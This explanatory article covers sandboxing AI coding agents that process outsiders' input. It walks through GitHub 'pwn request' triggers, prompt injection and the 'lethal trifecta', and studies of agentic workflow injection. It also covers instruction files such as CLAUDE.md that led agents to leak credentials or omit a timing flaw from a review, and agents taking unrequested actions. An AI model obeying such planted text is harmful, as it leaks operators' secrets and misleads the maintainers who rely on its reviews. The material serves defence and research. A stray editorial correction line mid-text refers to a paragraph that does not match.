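# Sandboxing AI coding agents that work on untrusted inputs

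## What changes when people outside the operator can reach a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it has finished a task. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and whose credentials and machines it uses. Programmers first used coding agents on their own code and machines, but many agents now also handle material from outsiders, meaning anyone who can give the agent text, files or tasks without having the operator's trust. For example, a public software project may have an agent review every change that a stranger proposes, and a hosted service may run one for anybody who signs up. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes, network addresses and credentials the agent can reach. It has to guarantee much more when outsiders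 are involved than when the only concern is the model's own mistakes.

The practice is already common. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the ready-made agent jobs that the big AI companies distribute. In September 2026 they found roughly 30,300 workflow files, which define automated jobs, naming Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 naming OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 naming Google's Gemini CLI Action. Strangers can trigger fewer jobs than these counts suggest, though how many fewer is unknown, because some are probably dormant and others start only when a project member asks.

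### The loop and the sandbox around it

A coding agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that does everything else. The harness gives the model a context containing the operator's instructions, the task, any instruction files in the project, and the results of earlier steps. The model responds with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out if allowed, adds the output to the context, and calls the model again. If a tool opens a file written by someone outside the operator, that person's text therefore becomes part of the input to the model's next decision.

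A coding agent's tools usually include a command line, which makes the agent about as powerful as the account it runs under. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, notes that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, since an agent that works from tests has to write code and run it. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but if that command launches another program, the harness cannot monitor what the second program does. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing limits through the operating system, beneath the harness, where they apply to every process, however it started.

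A sandbox consists of a boundary, a policy and a lifetime. The boundary is the mechanism that stops a process from reaching anything outside, and some mechanisms are much stronger than others. The policy defines what may cross the boundary. NVIDIA treats three rules as mandatory: no network connections except to known destinations, no writing outside the project's working directory, and no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. It also recommends blocking reads outside the working directory and supplying only the secrets that the current task needs. The lifetime is how long the environment exists before somebody destroys or rebuilds it. An old sandbox accumulates cached credentials, downloaded packages and code from earlier projects, which an attacker who breaks in can use.

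It's easy to set up a strong boundary and neglect the policy. A virtual machine with its own kernel, an open network connection and a deployment key inside protects the host computer quite well but does nothing to protect the key.

### What an automated repository job holds

Much of the exposure to outsiders comes through repository automation. A GitHub project can store workflows, which are files that list steps to run and the events that start them, such as new code, a proposed change, or a comment. When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts a runner, the machine that runs the job. GitHub gives the job a repository token, which is a credential for acting on that project, and access to the secrets the project's owners have stored for it, often keys to cloud accounts and package registries.

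Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign in November 2026 that ran credential-stealing code in more than 1,800 repositories and sent their secrets to the attacker. The attacker got in through stolen accounts, so the episode is evidence of what these jobs hold, but not of what strangers' contributions can do. Some of the access the attacker set up in cloud accounts remained even after every stolen secret was replaced.

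Strangers normally contribute through a fork pull request, in which they change a copy of the repository that they control and propose that the owners merge the change. The owners want to test the change automatically, which means running a stranger's code. GitHub offers two triggers for these tests, and their similar names are easy to confuse.

The `pull_request` trigger takes the workflow file from the proposed change, so a contributor can rewrite the job as well as the code it tests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that, because of this, the job for a change from a fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and approval rules limit who can use up the project's computing time. GitHub (2021) said it made the token read-only and withheld the secrets to protect against malicious users. The read-only token also prevents the job from doing simple chores such as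 labelling the pull request.

`pull_request_target` exists for those chores. It takes the workflow, and by default the code too, from the project's own main branch. Nothing from the fork runs, so GitHub considers it safe to give the job secrets and a token with write access. This stops being safe when a workflow author, wanting to test the contribution with secrets available, tells the job to fetch the contributor's version. Fetching the code doesn't run it, but the next step that builds, tests or installs it does, with the project's full privileges. Developers call this a "pwn request". Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who say that "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one" and that a trigger which fires on comments carries the same risk, because anyone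 may comment.

Attackers search in bulk for repositories that use the `pull_request_target` workflow trigger. The journalist 三木 (2026), in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*, reports the security company Wiz's findings on a campaign that began in March 2026. Six accounts sent more than 500 malicious pull requests aimed at this trigger, at least 475 of them within 26 hours in April. Under 10% succeeded, since most of the targeted projects had taken precautions, but that could still mean close to fifty successes, with very little effort per attempt.

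GitHub has since changed its defaults. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that blocks the common ways of fetching unreviewed fork code in a privileged job. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that the `pull_request_target` trigger would stop working in public repositories on that date unless a policy allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. GitHub also lists gaps in the checkout protection, such as code that a job fetches with another command.

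Agents seem to fit badly into this scheme because of GitHub's own test for safe use.

*(Correction: strike the paragraph directly above, which begins "How do agents fit into this scheme?". It speaks in the first person and about the report itself. The text below replaces it.)*

Agents fit this scheme badly. GitHub's condition for safe use is that a privileged job only inspects a contributor's code as data and never executes it. This condition doesn't guarantee safety when an agent reviews a pull request, because what a language model reads can affect which command it runs next. Agents also push maintainers towards the privileged trigger, because an agent normally needs a secret key to its model provider and `pull_request` withholds secrets from forks. Isbarov and colleagues ran into this with Google's workflow and switched its trigger to `pull_request_target` for their experiments, so their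 results for Gemini apply to a riskier set-up than the one Google distributes.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent processes that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that prompt injection works because models receive instructions and content as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably use a passage's source to decide how much weight to give it. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to do something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, whereas prompt injection harms the person the agent works for.

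UT Austin's lecture slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a file, issue or web page that the agent reads. An attack through a stranger's pull request is indirect, while an attack by a customer who writes the agent's task is closer to direct.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three conditions that lets an attacker use prompt injection to steal data. The agent has access to private data, processes untrusted content, and can communicate externally, so an attacker can have it fetch the data and send it out. His example is GitHub's own connector for agents, a single tool that could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. A typical review agent also meets all three conditions, because it has secrets on the runner,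 reads text from strangers, and can post public comments. An attacker can extract the secrets through a comment even if every other network connection is closed.

Removing any one element stops the theft, but according to the UT Austin slides, the task often requires one of them. An agent has to read a stranger's pull request to review it, so the operator can only prevent the theft by removing the secrets or the outward channel.

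The trifecta covers only disclosure. An agent with no access to secrets can still approve a malicious change or write a backdoor into the build, and Isbarov and colleagues include both among the possible outcomes. For either attack, the attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content and has some ability to make changes.

### Three settings

How much all this matters depends on where the agent runs.

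| | Developer's own machine | Agent triggered by a public repository | Service with many tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the task | The developer | The maintainers, though outsiders' titles and descriptions often go into the prompt | Each customer |
| Who writes the code | The developer and colleagues, plus authors of downloaded projects and packages | Maintainers, and any stranger who opens a pull request | Each customer, plus authors of whatever the customer imports |
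| Whose credentials are present | The developer's: login keys, cloud accounts, access tokens | The project's: repository token, stored secrets, model key | The customer's, and the service's own if it keeps them within reach |
| Who is harmed by a failure | The developer and the employer | Maintainers and everyone who installs the software | The customer, other customers and the service |

When a coding agent runs on a developer's machine, the task is trustworthy and somebody is usually watching, but outsiders can reach the agent through what the developer downloads. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two such flaws in Claude Code, both since patched. One could run a project's code, and the other could leak the user's keys, before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy.

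In a public repository, the agent often runs unattended, and anyone with a free account can reach it. Maintainers can require approval for each run. Isbarov and colleagues reasonably exclude this arrangement from their tests, because refusing a run blocks the service along with the attack, while approving it restores the exposure. A milder option is to restrict who can start jobs. GitHub (2026) added rules that let owners accept someone's code without letting that person run workflows.

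When several customers, or tenants, run agents on one service, the person instructing an agent may be the attacker. Faithfully following instructions then doesn't provide protection, so the service must isolate tenants from one another whatever the model does.

### Why limits meant for accidents fall short

Agents overstep even without an attacker. Rashidi cites a measurement in which they took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Modest precautions work well against such mistakes. A saved copy of the files undoes a bad deletion, a confirmation prompt catches an occasional strange command, and a list of forbidden commands blocks the well-known dangerous ones. Mistakes aren't directed at a goal, so an agent is unlikely to read a private key by accident and then also send it to someone who wants it.

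The UT Austin slides describe an attack in which a contributor's file tells the reviewing agent to upload the developer's private key. Restoring the files afterwards doesn't help, because the key has already left the machine. A confirmation prompt helps if the developer reads it. Blocking either reads outside the project or connections to unapproved addresses stops the attack. But blocking reads works only if the key is stored outside the project, and in a repository job it may not be. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub's checkout step wrote the repository token into the working copy.

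NVIDIA warns that users who face many confirmation prompts start approving them without reading. Vendors are also moving away from asking for confirmation at all. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans.

Lists of forbidden commands do worse. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around such lists and tests them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 real lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Such a list may still be adequate against a model that runs a dangerous command by mistake, since that model isn't searching for another way to write the command.

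Outsiders can also attack repeatedly. Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success after $n$ attempts would be $1 - 0.95^n$, or about 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, and this probably favours the attacker. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attack scenarios five times, and on GitHub every repeat had the same outcome as the first run. Five runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that success depends mostly on how well the attack matches the configuration. If so, an attacker can test attacks on a private copy of a popular workflow until one works, then use it against every project that copied the same file.

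## How does text written by an outsider come to direct the agent?

In a repository job, an outsider's text often reaches the agent because the workflow file puts it in the prompt. When an outsider opens an issue, GitHub starts the matching workflow and gives it a record of the event, including the issue's title and body. The maintainer who writes the workflow can put a placeholder for either field in the agent's prompt, and GitHub replaces it with the real text before the agent starts. The model then receives a single prompt written partly by the maintainer and partly by the outsider.

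Suppose an agent sorts new issues, and its harness lets it run commands. If an issue's body contains text that reads like another instruction, the model may request a command that the maintainer never wanted. The harness checks whether the agent may run such a command, but it cannot check whose words led to the request. If the command is allowed, the harness runs it with the job's token, even though every component is working as designed.

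Pull request titles and descriptions, comments, branch names and commit messages can all end up in the agent's prompt. GitHub warns in the documentation for its Copilot agent that when an event starts the agent automatically, the prompt may include input from untrusted users, so the owner should choose which tools the agent gets.

### Steering the agent and steering its output

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, call this flaw agentic workflow injection. They assume an attacker who can open issues, propose changes and comment, but can't touch the workflow files, the project's settings or its secrets. They describe two patterns:

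- **Prompt-to-agent injection:** the outsider's text steers the agent itself, which then misuses its own tools.
- **Prompt-to-script injection:** the outsider's text steers what the model writes, and an ordinary script later acts on that output as if it were trustworthy.

Prompt-to-script injection doesn't require an agent. A model that can only return text is enough, provided that a later step trusts the text.

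The paper's main example, simplified from a workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository, contains both. The workflow starts when anyone opens an issue. Its first job runs the Codex agent with a prompt that contains an instruction to choose labels, followed by the issue's title and body. A setting controls who may start the agent, but the workflow's author has set it to a wildcard that admits every GitHub user. Codex returns a short structured list of labels, and a second job attaches each one to the issue.

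The prompt-to-agent path ends in the first job, where the possible damage depends on Codex's tools and permissions. The prompt-to-script path continues into the second job, where the script attaches whatever labels Codex returns. The issue's author could influence those labels even if Codex had no tools. Checking each label against a fixed list would limit an attacker to causing a wrong choice among the permitted labels.

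A wrong label is a small harm on its own. It could matter more in a project that treats a label as a maintainer's approval to start another job, one of the guards that Wang and colleagues recommend. If that job checks that the label is present but not who applied it, an outsider might get the approval from the labelling agent instead of a maintainer.

Other prompt-to-script flaws are more serious. GitHub's official collection of starter workflows included one that posted a model's summary of each new issue as a comment. The workflow pasted the summary into the text of a shell command, so the shell could run part of the summary as a command with the job's token. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary through a variable, so the shell treats it as data. But the fix didn't reach the copies that other projects had already made, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows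 that still used the old version.

Google's example workflow for its Gemini action gave the model a batch of issues, and the model returned issue numbers with labels for each. The script validated the labels but did not check that the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so one malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or pull request. Google corrected the example after the researchers' report. More than 100 workflows had adopted it or a close variant.

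### Finding the flows without running them

Taint analysis looks for such paths by examining code without running it. The analyst lists the sources where an attacker's data enters, the sinks where that data could do harm, and the guards that make a path safe. A program then marks data from each source as tainted, follows it through every copy, and reports any path that reaches a sink without an effective guard.

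Wang and colleagues built an analyser of this kind, TaintAWI, for GitHub workflows. To compile its lists, they first studied reusable actions, which are packaged steps that any workflow can call. They collected 1,033 that seemed to be AI-assisted and used a language model to extract each one's inputs, outputs and access settings from its documentation and code. In a sample of 100 records, the model's answers matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields. Of the 1,033 actions, 301 turned out not to use a language model, 572 made plain model calls and 160 ran agents. Only 21 had a setting that controls who can start them, although 453 accepted a prompt and 371 passed model output to later steps.

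TaintAWI converts each workflow file into a graph that records the order of the steps and how data moves between steps and jobs. In the labelling example, taint enters with the issue body and flows into the Codex prompt. Because Codex is an agent with tools, this flow alone is enough for a prompt-to-agent report.

Conventional taint tracking has trouble following tainted text through a model, because the model's answer is not a copy of its input. TaintAWI therefore treats everything the model writes as tainted if any tainted text was in the prompt. It can then follow the list of labels out of the first job, into the second job's script and on to the command that edits the issue, which produces a prompt-to-script report. Without this rule, the number of confirmed flaws the tool covered fell from 496 to 103.

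The last step removes paths that an outsider can't trigger, such as those in a workflow that only starts for people with write access. A wildcard setting doesn't count as a guard. Neither does a warning about injection in the prompt, because nothing forces the model to follow it.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from public repositories. It reported 519 flaws, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, or about 3.7% of the workflows. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown. The researchers confirmed the flaws by manual review, so the 496 are open paths, not successful attacks on a model. They acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails.

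In 429 of the 496 cases, the path began with an issue's title or body, which means that the attacker needn't contribute any code.

Of the 496 cases, 419 involved prompt-to-script injection and 103 involved prompt-to-agent injection, with 26 involving both. Most of the flaws involve a script that uses a model's output without checking it, and many involve no agent. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which calls a model without tools, accounts for 393 of the cases.

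The flaws were also very unevenly spread across actions. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the study's counts.

| Reusable action | Can restrict who starts it | Workflows that use it | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per 100 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8 |
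| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7 |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4 |

The two actions with an access setting have the lowest ratios. The comparison is imperfect, because people use the actions for different jobs and copies of a few flawed templates inflate the figure for `ai-inference`. But the study's data on guards also suggest that access settings help. Before it discarded guarded paths, TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which outsiders' text could reach a model and do harm. Effective guards protected 362 of them. In 335 of those, the protection came at least partly from the action's own setting, while only 56 had an effective condition that the workflow's author had added. Workflow authors rarely add protection themselves, so the defaults that action developers choose probably matter a lot.

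Getting the flaws fixed was slow. The researchers prioritised 187 of the previously unknown flaws, all in repositories with at least one star or a successful workflow run. For 102 of these, the repository had no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to open a channel. They formally reported the other 85. By the time the paper was written, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

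### What static analysis misses

Wang and colleagues estimated how much TaintAWI overlooks by sampling 400 alerts that four other tools had raised and TaintAWI hadn't. Thirteen were real flaws, but the other tools raised thousands of alerts, so the full set could contain many more. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that all five tools miss. Known causes of misses include actions whose inputs nobody has catalogued, complicated shell scripts, and commands that a workflow assembles as it runs.

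The researchers suggest leaving the issue's text out of the prompt and passing only its number, so that the agent fetches the text with a restricted command. This separates the maintainer's instructions from the outsider's text, which may help the model tell them apart. But the outsider's text still reaches the model as the output of a tool. An analyser that follows text through the workflow file would probably miss this path, making the workflow look safer than it is.

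*CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a new check in CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine. The check looks in JavaScript and TypeScript code for untrusted input in system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives a model. This helps people who build AI applications, but many of the flows in the study run through workflow files and shell scripts instead.

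In October 2026, GitHub also previewed a scan for AI applications, which uses a language model to examine proposed code changes. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile*, the scan looks for paths by which untrusted content can reach a model with access to tools or data, and for agents with more power than their task requires. Its findings are advisory, so they don't block a merge, and the scan skips pull requests from forks.

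This scan is separate from the general vulnerability scan that GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) announced in the same month. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* explains that enabling one doesn't enable the other, so a maintainer who has turned on the general scan may wrongly assume that it covers prompt injection. Skipping forks matters less than it might seem, because maintainers usually write the workflows that contain these flaws. But a scan of code changes can only find ways for outside text to reach the agent, and doesn't inspect the text itself, such as an issue that a stranger opens the following week.

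### How often models follow injected text

TaintAWI assumes that an attacker can steer any model, but some models resist much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with support from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

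Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read. In the 15 coding scenarios, this was something like a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final response to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, coding scenarios had the lowest rate, 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools.

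Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but in a public repository anyone can read the workflow file, including the prompt and the permissions, so an attacker there starts with much of the same information.

The concealment requirement, by contrast, lowers the measured attack success rates. The more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but many of those attempts counted as failures only because the final response didn't fully conceal the attack. On an unattended runner, it helps little if the agent mentions the damage afterwards.

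None of the tested models is newer than 2025, so their rates may not describe the models that operators use now. There is some evidence of improvement. When the researchers replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It also describes a new public bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, co-sponsored by AI companies that apparently still expect people to find some.

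Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to a particular defence can get past it.

### Why a low success rate isn't a boundary

A model that resists most injection attempts is inadequate for the same reason as a 95% filter: an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. At a 0.5% success rate, that probability falls to 39%, but 500 attempts raise it to 92%. An attacker therefore needs roughly four times as many attempts against a model that is four times as resistant for the same chance of success. Opening an issue is free, so needing more attempts is not a strong deterrent.

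An attacker can also spread the attempts across many projects. If they send one issue to each of 500 projects, and each issue has a 2% chance of working, they can expect about ten successes, while each maintainer sees only one strange issue.

The competition's results partly support this simple model. Successes against each AI model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. But the chance of success clearly differed between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or around 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than average.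 The formula may therefore overestimate the risk to an operator whose set-up is hard to attack and underestimate it for one whose set-up is easy to attack, and it's hard to know in advance which kind one has.

Model resistance is still worth having. Attacks on the most resistant model in the competition succeeded one-seventeenth as often as attacks on the least resistant, a large benefit when switching models may require changing only a setting. Resistance stops careless attacks and forces a determined attacker targeting a particular project to make more attempts, which gives the maintainers more chances to notice. It also provides some protection when another safeguard has an undiscovered flaw.

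A model's resistance can't replace those other safeguards, however. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, so an attacker who beats the strongest model gets attacks that work widely. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to run. Resistance may help least against prompt-to-script injection, because the model only has to return a harmless-looking label or number that the next script fails to check.

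## How can a contributor's files and code subvert the agent that handles them?

An outsider who opens an issue controls only text. An outsider who opens a pull request also supplies files, and an agent that reviews or tests the change works in a directory that contains them. There are three ways for those files to take control of the job:

- **Instruction files.** The harness loads certain project files, such as CLAUDE.md, and presents them to the model as guidance from the operator. The attack succeeds only if the model follows them.
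- **Tool configuration.** Code checkers, editors and the harness itself read settings from the project directory, and some settings name a command or plug-in to run. The tool runs it whatever the model thinks of it. Researchers broke into CodeRabbit, a hosted review service, this way.
- **Executed code.** Installing packages, building the project or running its tests executes code that the contributor wrote. The attacker doesn't need to mislead the agent at all, because running the code is part of its job.

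A model that resists prompt injection helps only against hostile instruction files. Hostile configuration and code run as ordinary programs with the job's privileges, so the operator has to limit what those programs can reach, for instance by running the job on its own kernel.

### How an unmerged branch becomes trusted guidance

Projects keep instruction files to tell agents their conventions, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. An instruction file is useful only if the model follows it, so the harness presents it as coming from the operator. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's GitHub action directs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

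The harness recognises these files by their name and location, and has no record of who wrote them. On a developer's own project this rarely matters, since the author is usually the developer or a colleague. In an automated review, it allows config-file injection, which is prompt injection through an instruction file:

1. An outsider adds an instruction file to a branch, or edits the existing one, and opens a pull request.
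2. The workflow's checkout step copies a trial merge of that branch and the main branch onto the runner.
3. The harness starts in that directory, finds the file and loads it as operator guidance.
4. The model begins reviewing the pull request, with its author's instructions already in force.

No maintainer has approved anything by this point. The model can't distinguish the outsider's file from one the owners wrote, because the harness presents both the same way.

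The `pull_request` trigger, the usual safeguard for strangers' changes, limits the job's credentials, but the agent still loads the contributor's instruction file.

### Testing the attack on live repositories

GitInject, published by Isbarov and colleagues in June 2026, tests such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, the framework creates a new public repository, installs a real agent workflow with working secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. The framework checks the outcome, such as whether a credential appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call.

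The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and around Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacks were designed to steal credentials, bias a review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every scenario applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack succeeded with at least one model. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

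The table compares attacks placed in a pull request or issue with those placed in an instruction file. It leaves out the billing attack and the tests on Cline's workflow.

| Model | Successful attacks through pull request or issue text | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
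| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in pull request or issue text, but seven followed both attacks in an instruction file. In ten of 14 comparisons on those seven models, the same attack worked from the instruction file but failed from the pull request's description.

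The clearest example involves the key that Google's agent uses to call its model. The Gemini harness removes this key from the environment of any command it starts, but a command could still read the environment of the harness process. When the researchers put the request for the key in the pull request's description, none of the three Gemini models delivered it in any of the five runs. When they put it in GEMINI.md, all three delivered the key every time. The process boundary was equally weak in both cases, so the difference came from how much trust the harness gave the text.

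Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had followed them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers can't tell whether capability, training or the system prompt caused the resistance.

GitHub's rules for forks limit how far the Claude and Codex results apply to public projects. Both review jobs ran on `pull_request`, so by default the agent would not receive its model key when the pull request came from a fork. A stolen read-only token would mostly expose code that is already public. The danger is greater when a project gives the job more access, as the Gemini workflow did in these tests.

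### Making the reviewer overlook a flaw

Some of the attacks don't steal anything. In one scenario, the pull request adds a module meant to stop other websites from submitting forged requests in a user's name. The module checks a secret token with an ordinary comparison, which takes slightly longer the more characters match. An attacker who measures the delay may be able to work out the token piece by piece. Reviewers should ask for a comparison that always takes the same time.

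The pull request also adds an instruction file that puts this kind of check outside the reviewer's scope, on the pretext that another team handles it. Claude flagged the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude raised only issues unrelated to security and described the comparison as properly handled.

A script can't easily detect a missing criticism, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judge these reviews and then checked every verdict themselves. They tested only this one subtle defect, so it's unclear whether an instruction file could also make a reviewer ignore a blatant backdoor.

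### How much five runs can establish

The repeated runs on GitHub always gave the same result, which might mean the attacks depended on exact wording. To check, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each delivery route, then ran them against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 instruction-file versions worked, and all 20 pull-request versions failed.

That makes a fluke of wording unlikely for this model and these attacks, but five failures are still weak evidence of safety. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small number of trials. When none of $n$ runs succeeds, the upper limit is

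$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For five runs, this gives an upper limit of 43.4%. An attack that worked 43.4% of the time would still fail all five runs in about 6% of experiments. By the same formula, lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 73 runs without a success. Likewise, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

A zero in the table therefore means that a particular attack failed in a handful of attempts, and it doesn't measure how safe the model is.

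### GitLab and Hugging Face

Config-file injection needs only a checkout that puts the contributor's file where the harness will load it, so it shouldn't depend on GitHub. To check this, the researchers took two attacks on Claude Code, one that steals a token and one that biases a review, and adapted them to GitLab and to an agent that handles pull requests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. Both attacks, delivered through CLAUDE.md, worked in five of five runs on both platforms.

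The token theft and the biased review both failed on GitLab when delivered through the pull request's description, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked in all five runs and the biased review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts the description as much as the instruction file, but they didn't inspect the agent to confirm this. They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results don't describe GitLab's own agent, Duo.

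### Why simulators gave the wrong answer

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, in which the agent calls a tool and the test software returns an invented result. This takes less work than creating a repository for every run, but the invented result may leave out the details that make an attack succeed.

The researchers ported a set of repository attacks to three simulators and compared the results with what happened on GitHub. Each of the 69 cases combined an attack, a model and a task, and the attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of them.

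| Simulator | Real attacks missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the results on GitHub more often than AgentDojo did because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. They identified none of the attacks that succeeded.

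The misses occurred because the simulated runners held no credentials. A model could follow the attacker's instruction exactly, but the simulated command returned nothing, so the simulator recorded the attack as a failure. The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo let a command read a secret or contact an outside server when the real sandbox would have blocked it.

The 71.4% figure isn't AgentDojo's general error rate, because six of the ten attacks in the set relied on things that exist only on a real runner, which these simulators weren't designed to represent. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 real successes, and its 95% interval runs from 45.4% to 88.3%. Even so, an operator can learn little about a repository job from a good score in one of these simulators.

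Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. A hostile test put instructions in an error log, and an agent that repaired failing tests then moved a release label onto unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the job never started from a stranger's fork because GitHub omits information that the workflow needs to run.

### What each defence costs

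The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They measured how much the defences impaired legitimate reviewing with five tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Which attacks remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Don't store the repository token in the checkout (`persist-credentials: false`) | 5 | 6 | Four biased reviews, theft of the Gemini key, inflated bill |
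| Restrict the agent's tools, including its shell | 4 | 5 | Four biased reviews, inflated bill |
| Delete Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Both attacks in the pull request's description, inflated bill |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | None of those tested |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge the change |
| First three defences together | 4 | 2 | Biased review through the description, inflated bill |
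| First three plus the trusted-author rule | 3 | 0 | None of those tested |

Not storing the token is the obvious first step, since it takes one line and had no downside in these tests. It can't protect the Gemini key, which the job stores elsewhere.

Removing the shell stopped every credential theft in the set, because each one needed a command to find the secret. It didn't stop the biased reviews, because an agent needs no tools to leave out a sentence that the attacker wants omitted. Preventing the agent from merging doesn't correct a biased review either. It does give a person the chance to catch what the agent missed, but that person may be relying on the agent to point out the problems.

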